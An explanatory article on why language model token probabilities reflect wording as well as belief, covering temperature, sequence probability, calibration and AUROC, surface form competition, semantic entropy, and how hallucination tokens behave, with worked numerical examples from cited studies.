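# Token probabilities and confidence in claims: lexical and epistemic uncertainty in language models

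## What a language model's probabilities are assigned to

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every candidate for the next small piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to write by picking one piece, adding it to the text and computing the probabilities again. Each piece of an answer therefore has a probability between 0 and 1. If a model gives 0.97 to "Paris" after a question about the capital of France, that number is the probability that "Paris" comes next in the text, which is not necessarily the model's confidence that the capital is Paris.

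According to a widely cited thesis, a language model's token probabilities do not measure its confidence in claims. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) describes them as "representing lexical confidence", meaning how strongly a model favours one wording over others. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) says they express uncertainty over ways of putting a claim and "not epistemic uncertainty over claims themselves". Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the outcome itself, so someone who knows everything about a fair coin still cannot say how the next toss will land.

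The two groups had much the same complaint but proposed different solutions. Kuhn and colleagues keep the model's probabilities but add together those of answers that share a meaning. Lin and colleagues train a model to write out its confidence, as "90%" or "high", instead of using the probabilities.

Others have reached the thesis in different ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found that a correct multiple-choice option in unusual words could score lower than a wrong option in common ones. Philosophers discuss the thesis in terms of credences, which Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, define as degrees of confidence in propositions. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but doubt that current experiments measure them. *Are language models rational?* (2024)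 states the thesis most directly, saying that the probabilities "concern the next token, not the strength of belief".

### From text to token probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, chunks of text that range from a single character to a whole word. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and merges neighbouring pairs according to a fixed list of rules. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, turns "than" into one token, although "tha" followed by "n" would spell the same word.

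For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a real number, the logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total, so that the values are positive and add up to 1:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{u_v/\tau}}$$

Here $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can change. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) calculate the probabilities for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". At a temperature of 1, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At 10, the four probabilities are nearly equal, with "all" at 0.27.

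The network's learned parameters and the ranking of the words are the same at all of those settings, but the probability of "all" ranges from about a quarter to nearly 1. A token probability therefore means little without its temperature. The natural reference point is a temperature of 1, at which the logits enter the softmax unchanged.

Decoding is the procedure for choosing tokens from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so the same input always yields the same text. Random sampling draws each token with the probability the model assigns to it. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.55 as the first token and "Paris" has 0.45. Greedy decoding starts with "The", even if that 0.55 is split among a dozen different sentences, each less likely than the one-word answer "Paris".

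### Strings as outcomes

The probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule. For an answer $s$ made of tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and a question $x$,

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens of the answer before the $i$-th. Jurafsky and Martin use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Say, with invented numbers, that a model gives 0.80 to "Charles", then 0.95 to "Darwin" given "Charles", then 0.90 to a marker that ends the text. The product is 0.684. Programs usually add logprobs (the logarithms of the token probabilities) instead of multiplying, because a product over hundreds of tokens becomes too small to store accurately.

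Without the end marker, the product is 0.76, the probability that the answer *begins* with "Charles Darwin", which includes longer answers such as "Charles Darwin, in 1859". Including the end marker gives the sequence probability, 0.684, which is the chance of generating exactly "Charles Darwin" and then stopping. If someone sampled the model many thousands of times at a temperature of 1, about 68% of the replies would be that string and nothing more.

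The total probability of 1 is therefore divided among strings. In the example, the remaining 0.316 is spread over "Darwin", "It was Charles Darwin", "Alfred Russel Wallace", a refusal and every other text the vocabulary allows, including gibberish. The chain rule has no term for a string's meaning or for whether two strings agree.

Strictly, a language model assigns probabilities to token sequences, and many sequences can produce the same text. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, count hundreds for "Hello, world". The tokenizer produces only one of these, so the others never occur in training data, yet the softmax gives each of them some probability. The probability of a text is therefore a sum over all its token sequences. Because the others typically add little, people usually approximate the sum by its largest term, the probability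 of the standard encoding.

### What training makes of the numbers

Training determines what a token probability estimates. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in enormous amounts of text. Its penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Over many examples, the penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often tokens follow each other in such text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

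Developers then post-train the model, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on preferences or rewards, which push it towards responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that this changes what the output probabilities should be. Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that estimates how often "heads" appears in truthful reports of the tosses should give that word a probability of 0.6, but a model that scores a point for each toss it guesses correctly should give it a probability of 1, because guessing tails even occasionally lowers its expected score. In their view, the overconfidence that researchers keep finding in post-trained models is a result of guessing well, so it is a category error to call it a failure.

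Real systems fall somewhere between these two ideals. Instruction tuning uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, and reward training usually includes a term that keeps the model close to its earlier distribution. How much these stages change the probabilities has to be measured. To interpret any result about "the model's probabilities", a reader needs to know which kind of model produced them.

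Access to these probabilities also matters. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, divide methods into white-box ones, which use a model's probabilities or internal states, and black-box ones, which use only the text it returns. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a grey-box class between them for services that expose token probabilities and little else. Under the two-way division, methods that use those probabilities count as white-box. Lin and colleagues could obtain logprobs for GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid interface, but Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pinocchio* that many commercial models no longer return them.

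Anyone who can ask a model the same question repeatedly can estimate the probability of a short answer by counting how often it appears. If 60 out of 100 replies are the identical string, its probability at that temperature is about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.05. The method does not work for a paragraph, because no two samples are likely to match.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whether a number counts as confidence depends on its calibration and discrimination, which are two ways it can relate to correctness. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When the match is exact, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Geng and colleagues make much the same distinction between absolute and relative confidence scores.

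Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three invented ways of scoring them.

| | Flat score | Two-level score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1–4 (right) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Answer 5 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Answers 6–7 (right) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Answers 8–10 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
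| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The flat score puts every answer in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its error is zero. The two-level score also has zero error, since four of the five answers at 0.8 are right and two of the five at 0.4 are right. The inflated score has an error of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37 when the bins are a tenth wide. If the bins are twice as wide, 0.95 and 0.85 share a bin and the error drops to 0.31, even though the scores and answers are the same.

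AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The two-level score orders 12 of them correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 backwards, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The flat score ties on all 24 and gets 0.5, the value for chance. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the four wrong answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point with a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

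This problem also occurs in practice. On one of Lin and colleagues' two arithmetic test sets, a constant-guess baseline had a calibration error of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for the confidence their trained model wrote out.

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends on both properties. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) restates the meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the score. It starts with a base-rate term that depends only on overall accuracy, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, then adds a term for miscalibration and subtracts one for separating easy cases from hard ones. For the flat score, both of these terms are zero, so the total is 0.24. For the two-level score, separation subtracts 0.04. For the inflated score, separation subtracts the full 0.24, the most possible, but miscalibration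 adds 0.29, so the total is 0.29, the worst of the three.

That last result should not count too heavily against the inflated score. Anyone with some answers marked right or wrong could relabel 0.95 as 1 and 0.85 as 0, which would make the score perfect. Relabelling can often fix bad calibration, but it cannot help the flat score, which does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The repair works only for questions like those used to make it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that calibration is a property of a score on a particular set of questions. If answers 1 to 4 are left out of the table, the only remaining answer at 0.8 is wrong, so the score is miscalibrated on that smaller set.

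*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that an AUROC of 0.71 is typical of published results. In the paper's simulation with a well-calibrated score, a system at that level can cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, but it must also withhold 52% of its correct answers. That loss falls below 5% only once AUROC reaches 0.95.

Researchers disagree about which measure should come first. Kuhn and colleagues prefer AUROC for free-form answers because a Brier score would require the total probability of all the ways to say the correct answer, which nobody can compute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reply in effect that a ranking is less useful in deployment, where people need to interpret the confidence score itself. They also found no calibration figures in nine public reports on recent models, from Llama 3 to GPT-5.5, so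 the evidence has to come mostly from other sources.

### Two arguments inside one thesis

The claim that token probabilities are merely lexical rests on two arguments, which are often presented as one. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives both in a single passage. The paraphrase argument is that a claim can be worded in many ways, so its probability is split among the wordings. The truth argument is that a sentence can be highly probable as text and still be false.

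An example from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) shows where the paraphrase and truth arguments apply. A model assessing a patient assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", two phrases for the same judgement, which add up to 0.60. Checking such sums against reference cases might then show that a language probability of 0.60 corresponds to a 0.51 chance that the patient's condition is urgent. The paraphrase argument concerns the step from 0.45 to 0.60, and the truth argument concerns the step from 0.60 to 0.51.

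To test the paraphrase argument, an experimenter adds up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings and checks whether the total predicts correctness better than the probability of a single string. To test the truth argument, the experimenter first removes the effect of wording, either by summing in the same way or by using questions that allow only one form of answer, and then measures calibration and discrimination. The remedy that Kuhn and colleagues propose can work only if the truth argument is at least partly wrong, because regrouping probabilities over text by meaning would not add information about facts if those probabilities carried none.

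## How paraphrase divides the probability of a claim

The probabilities of all complete answers sum to 1, and people can word almost any claim in many ways. The probability of a single string is therefore usually lower than the probability that the model makes the claim in one wording or another. Lin and colleagues contrast this with human confidence: someone who thinks a vaccine will probably work is confident in the vaccine, however they word it.

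Most machine-learning systems don't have this problem because their outputs are mutually exclusive. As Kuhn and colleagues note, an image that belongs to class 17 does not also belong to class 29. The probability that an image classifier gives to "cat" is therefore its probability for the claim that the picture shows a cat. A language model, by contrast, can express the claim that Paris is the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" or thousands of other outputs, so the claim's probability is divided among them.

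### The capital of France, counted two ways

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the argument with two invented sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?"

| Probability of the string | With a rival city | With a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| 0.4 | "Rome" | "It's Paris" |
| 0.1 | "London" | "London" |
| Entropy over strings | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.94 | 0.33 |

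Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability, $H = -\sum p \ln p$, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.35, 0.37 and 0.23, which add up to 0.94 before rounding.

To count by meaning, one first adds up the strings that say the same thing. The semantic probability of a meaning $c$, given a question $x$, is

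$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

In the paraphrase column, Paris has a total probability of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and London has 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. In the rival-city column, every string has its own meaning, so the probabilities and entropy stay the same.

The missing 0.62 is uncertainty about wording. When the model names Paris, it uses the short form five times in nine and the longer form four times in nine. That split has an entropy of 0.69, and 90% of replies name Paris, so wording contributes 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. For any set of answers, entropy over strings equals entropy over meanings plus the average entropy of the wording within each meaning. Entropy over strings can therefore overstate uncertainty about the answer but never understate it.

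Both columns contain the same numbers, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so no formula that uses only these numbers can distinguish a model that names the wrong city half the time from one that names Paris nine times in ten. A person or another program has to read the answers to distinguish the two models.

### What a string's probability implies about the claim

A semantic probability is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

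$$p(c \mid x) \ \ge\ p(s \mid x) \quad \text{for every string } s \text{ that expresses } c$$

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, state this bound for several strings at once. The semantic probability of a meaning is at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct sampled strings that express it. The two are rarely equal, because sampling seldom produces every wording. The semantic probability is also at most 1 minus the total probability of the distinct sampled strings with other meanings, since that probability can't count toward this meaning.

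The invented model gave "Charles Darwin" a probability of 0.684 as the author of *The Origin of Species*, so the probability that it names Darwin in some form must lie between 0.684 and 1. If "Alfred Russel Wallace" has a probability of 0.02, the upper bound drops to 0.98. If the answer had instead been a full sentence with a probability of 0.03, the probability of the claim could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.98. A high sequence probability therefore guarantees that the claim's probability is high, but a low one leaves it uncertain. A sequence probability above 0.5 also shows which meaning the model favours, since the other meanings share less than 0.5. When a sampled string has a probability close to 1, Ciosek and colleagues can infer that the entropy over meanings is close to zero without drawing another sample.

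The gap between a string and its claim has an exact form. If each string has one meaning, then

$$p(s \mid x) = p(c \mid x) \times p(s \mid c, x)$$

where the last factor is the share of the claim's probability that goes to this wording. For "Paris" in the paraphrase column, 0.5 = 0.9 × 5/9. Only that last factor is lexical confidence in the strict sense. A sequence probability multiplies it by the semantic probability, so calling the whole product lexical goes too far.

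In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) model the probability of a sentence as depending on how likely its message is and on whether the sentence expresses that message grammatically. For simplicity, they treat each choice of wording as part of the message. GPT-2 gave a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People write about one moon much more often than about several, and the likelier message outweighed the grammatical error.

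#### Underconfidence only

When sequence probabilities are read as confidence, paraphrase alone can make a model look underconfident, but not overconfident. If the model's semantic probabilities are perfectly calibrated, its accuracy over a set of questions equals the average semantic probability of its answers. The average sequence probability cannot be higher than that, because each answer's sequence probability is at most its semantic probability.

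If a model's answers have an average sequence probability of 0.9 but only 70% of them are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Adding the probabilities of each answer's other wordings can only raise the average, so the overconfidence stays the same or grows. The overconfidence of post-trained models must therefore have a cause other than paraphrase.

Paraphrase lowers the string probability of some claims more than others, because a year has few natural wordings and an explanation has many. A model could give a semantic probability of 0.9 to an explanation whose likeliest wording gets 0.01, and a semantic probability of 0.3 to a year that it nearly always writes as four digits. Ranking the two claims by the probability of their likeliest wording would put the year far ahead. Paraphrase can therefore damage discrimination as well as calibration. If every claim lost the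 same fraction of its probability, a fixed rescaling would correct the underconfidence.

A similar split occurs when a question has several right answers. If a model is asked to name a prime number below 208 and spreads a probability of 0.92 evenly over the 46 correct answers, each one gets 0.02. When Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic questions with several right answers, confidence taken from the probabilities of its answer tokens was far too low. Summing over paraphrases would not have helped, since 3 and 5 are different answers. The relevant total for such questions is the summed probability of all the correct answers.

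### Surface form competition

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from multiple-choice tests. Testers often append each option to the question, compute its sequence probability and count the most probable option as the model's choice. Holtzman and colleagues argue that this method underrates models, because strings that are not among the options take up some of the probability. They call this effect surface form competition.

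One test question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little probability, so a worse option in more common words can score higher. In another example, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability.

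Competition of this kind can produce overconfidence if someone rescales the probabilities. In an invented example, a model gives 0.50 to "Bathtub", which is not one of the answer options, 0.03 to "Puddle", 0.01 to "Whirlpool bath" and almost nothing to the other options. The 0.03 is suitably low for a wrong answer. But users of multiple-choice tests commonly divide the options' probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1, which raises "Puddle" to about 0.75. After this rescaling, an option's probability is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the probability of the claim.

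#### Dividing out the wording

Holtzman and colleagues propose to correct for rare wording by dividing. They compute the probability of an option $y$ after the full question $x$, then its probability after a short stub that indicates only the type of task, and score the option by the ratio:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The logarithm of this ratio, called the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, measures how much more probable the question makes the option. A phrase that is rare everywhere makes both the numerator and the denominator small, so its rarity largely cancels out.

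In one example, the model has to complete "The bar closed because" with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" the higher probability, though bars usually close because it is late. The corrected score compares each completion's probability after the full prompt with its probability after the stub, which here is the single word "because". Mentioning that the bar closed raises the probability of "it was 3 AM" by a larger factor, so that completion gets the higher corrected score.

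The correction gave the best or equal-best accuracy on 62.5% of the test sets for the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The results varied a great deal from test to test, as these four show (accuracy in per cent):

| Test | Sequence probability | Average logprob per token | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
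| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On OpenBookQA, changing only how the token probabilities are read raises the same model's accuracy from somewhat above the 25% chance level to more than half. The token probabilities therefore already contained the information needed to choose those answers, but the usual way of reading them obscured it.

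The losses may have occurred because the correction assumes that an option's general probability is unrelated to whether it is right, which was false for both HellaSwag and ARC Easy. Many of the wrong options in HellaSwag are machine-written continuations that stay on topic but read oddly. That oddness is evidence against them, and the correction divides it out. In ARC Easy, Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the right answers, so a high general probability was evidence that an option was right.

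Better accuracy does not prove that competition was the cause, so Holtzman and colleagues tried to remove competition directly. They used COPA, a test in which the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, and reversed its questions. The original format compares two endings to "The bar closed because". The reversed format compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". The scored string is the same in both cases, so no other wording competes with it. This made individual scores much steadier. "It was 3:30AM" was about 55 times less probable than "it was 3 AM" in the original format, but the two scored almost the same in the reversed one.

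Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain sequence probability does worse than the corrected score. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of plain sequence probability, that accuracy should have risen on the reversed questions, which remove competition. For the four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest, it changed by 0, +1.0, −0.2 and −1.6 percentage points. The largest model scored 85.2% on the original questions with plain probability, 89.2% with the correction, and 83.6% on the reversed questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed questions read less naturally, which could have masked a gain. All methods agree on the reversed questions, but this isn't evidence either way, because they rank the options identically whenever the scored string is the same.

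### How much competition can matter

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, looked for a way to measure competition separately from accuracy. For each option, they consider the set of all strings with the same meaning. The amount of competition is the total probability of these sets minus the total probability of the options as printed. Nobody can list the sets in full, but they do not overlap, so their total probability is at most 1. Competition is therefore at most 1 minus the total probability of the printed options.

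Competition cannot have changed the choice if the total probability of all strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose that "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35. All other strings then have a combined probability of 0.10. Even if every one of them were a synonym for "Puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, still below "Whirlpool bath".

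The test gives a clear result only when the listed options receive nearly all of the probability. When a prompt contained the question without the options, the options together typically received a few per cent. Competition could then be anywhere from near zero to 0.97, since the rest of the probability might have gone to other answers, refusals or text that did not answer the question.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then put the options into the prompt. The table gives their results on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, when the prompt also included one worked example. "Unaffected" is the share of questions on which competition cannot have changed the model's choice.

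| Model | Probability on options: hidden → shown | Accuracy: hidden → shown | Unaffected, options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 3% → 98% | 33.9% → 27.3% | 78% |
| GPT-3 curie | 3% → 99% | 34.2% → 26.4% | 79% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4% → 99% | 38.5% → 41.2% | 88% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3% → 99% | 34.2% → 54.3% | 98% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% → 100% | 47.5% → 65.3% | 100% |

Showing each model the options nearly eliminated competition. Accuracy rose sharply for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had both been further trained on instructions. It hardly changed for the base model davinci and fell almost to chance for the base models OPT and curie.

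Accuracy may have fallen because this format requires the model to answer with a letter, and a weak base model may be unable to match letters to answers. The fall therefore does not show that competition had been harmless. When the prompt listed the options as running text and the model had to produce the answer itself rather than a letter, OPT's accuracy was 30.8%, still below the 33.9% it reached without seeing the options. Accuracy depends on how well a model handles the format as well as on how its probability is divided, so changes in accuracy are a poor measure of competition.

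Wiegreffe and colleagues also reproduced the large gain on OpenBookQA: with the options hidden, the correction raised davinci's accuracy from 33.6% to 57.8%. With the options shown, it often lowered accuracy, and text-davinci-003 fell from 65.3% to 52.9% on MMLU. They doubt that the correction works as intended. It never adds up the probabilities of synonyms, and it is not guaranteed to pick the option whose meaning has the highest total probability. It also creates a new bias against popular answers, because an option that suits many questions has a high denominator. The corrected score is not a probability, since it can exceed 1, so it can rank options but cannot serve as a confidence level without further calibration.

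Later work has applied the correction selectively. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of scoring options that the prompt does not show, using 15 base models. A version of the correction was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA and for none on HellaSwag. Gu and colleagues recommend it for three tests whose answers tend to contain unexpected phrases, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applied it to the same three. They also found that strong models score much higher when the prompt shows the options. Llama 3 70B answered 93.7% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly with the options shown and 69.0% without them. Surface form competition is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for capable models in multiple-choice tests, but it remains one wherever a model has to generate its own wording, as it does in ordinary use.

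### Could one simply add up the paraphrases?

Lin and colleagues concede in a footnote that one can sometimes recover a claim's probability by adding up the probabilities of its paraphrases. This is the obvious objection to the paraphrase argument, but they reply that for a complex claim the set of paraphrases "will be vast and hard to demarcate". The difficulty of demarcating the set is separate from the problem of its size, and more serious.

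A single claim can be worded in very many ways. A sentence with five places where a writer can choose among four interchangeable expressions has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, and one with ten such places has over a million. If a model assigned the claim a total probability of 0.9, spread evenly over those million or more versions, each version would have a probability below one in a million.

Counting sampled replies can estimate the probability of a meaning, as it does for a short string, without listing every possible wording. If 90 of 100 replies name Paris, in whatever words, the semantic probability of that answer is about 0.9. Sampling produces wordings in proportion to their probability, so the count also accounts for the millions that never appear. The method needs only a judge who can tell whether two replies say the same thing.

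Adding up the probabilities of all the strings that express a meaning assumes that strings fall into sharply separated groups. Kuhn and colleagues note that sameness of meaning must therefore be an equivalence relation, so that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. They count two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" implies that Paris is the capital of France only when it answers a question about France's capital.

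Real paraphrases often fail this standard. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing language models across languages, argues that paraphrases usually carry somewhat different information, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes how equivalence depends on context. Some words are only sometimes interchangeable, an idiom matches its plain counterpart only when read idiomatically, and a question can work as a request in conversation. Even the terms in the standard example of surface form competition are not strict synonyms, since a whirlpool bath is one kind of bathtub.

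The choice of grouping can change the result considerably. Suppose that a model answers the question of when *The Origin of Species* came out with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "24 November 1859" | 0.10 |
| "November 1859" | 0.15 |
| "1859" | 0.60 |
| "The 1850s" | 0.15 |

Each answer implies the one below it, but not the reverse. If two answers share a meaning only when each implies the other, there are four meanings, and the most likely has probability 0.60. Someone who wants the year would add the probabilities of the first three and get 0.85. Someone who wants the decade would add all four and get 1. All three probabilities are correct, but they belong to different claims, and the model's distribution over strings does not determine which claim the questioner had in mind.

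For some uses, phrases can be grouped in advance. Dixon has the user declare a short list of possible states before looking at any output, and assign phrases to each. In his medical example, where the two phrases for an urgent case had probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, rewording the prompt without changing the evidence might shift them to 0.20 and 0.40. This changes which phrase is most likely, but the urgent state still has 0.60. Routine follow-up has 0.25, a reply that there is too little information has 0.10, and phrases the user did not foresee have 0.05. Dixon keeps that remainder separate instead of dividing it among the states, so the probability of the urgent state is at least 0.60 and at most 0.65.

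In his experiments, mostly on financial text, the estimates for such states stayed largely stable when he paraphrased the prompt, though the order of the evidence still affected them. So the objection holds for questions with short answers or a fixed set of outcomes, where the sum is well defined and sampling can estimate it. For a paragraph of advice or a historical explanation, someone must first decide what counts as the same claim, and readers may disagree about that.

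## Why a probable sentence need not be a true one

If every claim had only one possible wording, a sentence's probability would be the probability that the model makes that claim, because there would be no paraphrases to include. Even then, a probable claim could be false. Xiong and colleagues give the example of the false sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word fits the words around it.

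The example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" has no reported probabilities from any model, so it illustrates the argument without testing it. A sequence can't be more probable than its least probable token, so one surprising word is enough to make a sentence improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 0.03 to "brown" after "Chocolate milk comes from" and then 0.95 to "cows". The two words together have a probability below 0.03, and the low probability is on "brown", the word that makes the sentence false. The example counts against token probabilities as a guide to truth only if "brown" is also likely, or at least more likely than the start of a true continuation.

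People often write "chocolate milk comes from brown cows" without asserting it. According to KSAT's *About 17.3 million Americans believe 'chocolate milk comes from brown cows'* (2017), a local news report on a dairy-industry poll, 7% of 1,000 American adults chose that answer. A model that assigns a high probability to "brown cows" near the end of such a headline has predicted the text correctly and made no mistake about milk, but the same prediction in a dairy-science textbook would be a mistake. A sentence's probability can therefore count as confidence in its claim only where the surrounding text calls for an assertion. The example shows that words that fit their context can form a false sentence, but not how far a model's probabilities depart from the truth when someone asks a question and wants the right answer.

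### Words after a false start

Each token's probability is conditional on the earlier words, whether or not they are true. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* and answers "Alfred Russel Wallace". It might give 0.021 to "Alfred", 0.98 to "Russel", 0.99 to "Wallace" and 0.98 to the end marker, for a product of 0.02. Only the 0.021 has much to do with who wrote the book. The other three reflect how the name continues, and it is reasonable for them to be high because almost everyone who writes "Alfred Russel" goes on to write "Wallace".

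Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found this pattern in real errors. They used model responses in which annotators had marked every passage that contradicted a source document or had no basis in it. For four chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, they recomputed the probabilities at each token and tested how well these separated marked tokens from unmarked ones. At the first token of a marked passage, the entropy of the model's distribution gave an AUROC close to 0.8, though the figure varied widely between responses. At later tokens it was only slightly above 0.5. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so entropy barely distinguished most of a typical error from unmarked text.

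Spelling may account for some of that difference. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that in five reasoning models, when a word takes several tokens, the later tokens have higher average certainty than the first. Digits, punctuation and mathematical symbols also scored higher than ordinary words. The first token of an error usually begins a word, while the unmarked tokens that Snel and Oh compared it with include many word endings.

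Zhou and colleagues also averaged certainty over whole responses to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The averages were better at identifying which questions a model tends to get right than which of its responses to a single question was right. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures of certainty they tried were close to chance at distinguishing right from wrong responses to the same question. Pooling responses to different questions can hide this. For example, a model might answer an easy question ten times, get nine right, and have a certainty score of 1 every time. It might then answer a hard question ten times, get one right, and have a certainty score of 0 every time. The AUROC over all twenty responses is 0.9, but within either question it is 0.5, which is chance. In the study, leaving the later pieces of words out of the averages did not consistently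 improve the results, so spelling cannot be the whole problem.

A wrong answer can also lead a model to make further false claims. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of these mistakes and GPT-4 87%. The probability of a claim in such an explanation is conditional on the wrong answer, so it can be high even if the model would reject the claim on its own.

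None of this makes the first false word likely. "Alfred" still had a probability of only 0.021. A false answer is probable from the start only if something in the training text or the later training raises its probability.

### What people write and what is so

One cause is reporting bias, the tendency to leave the obvious unsaid. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "people murder" is a more likely word pair than "people breathe". Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. A model that matched those counts would give "green" a probability of about 0.81 if it had to choose between the two colours before "banana".

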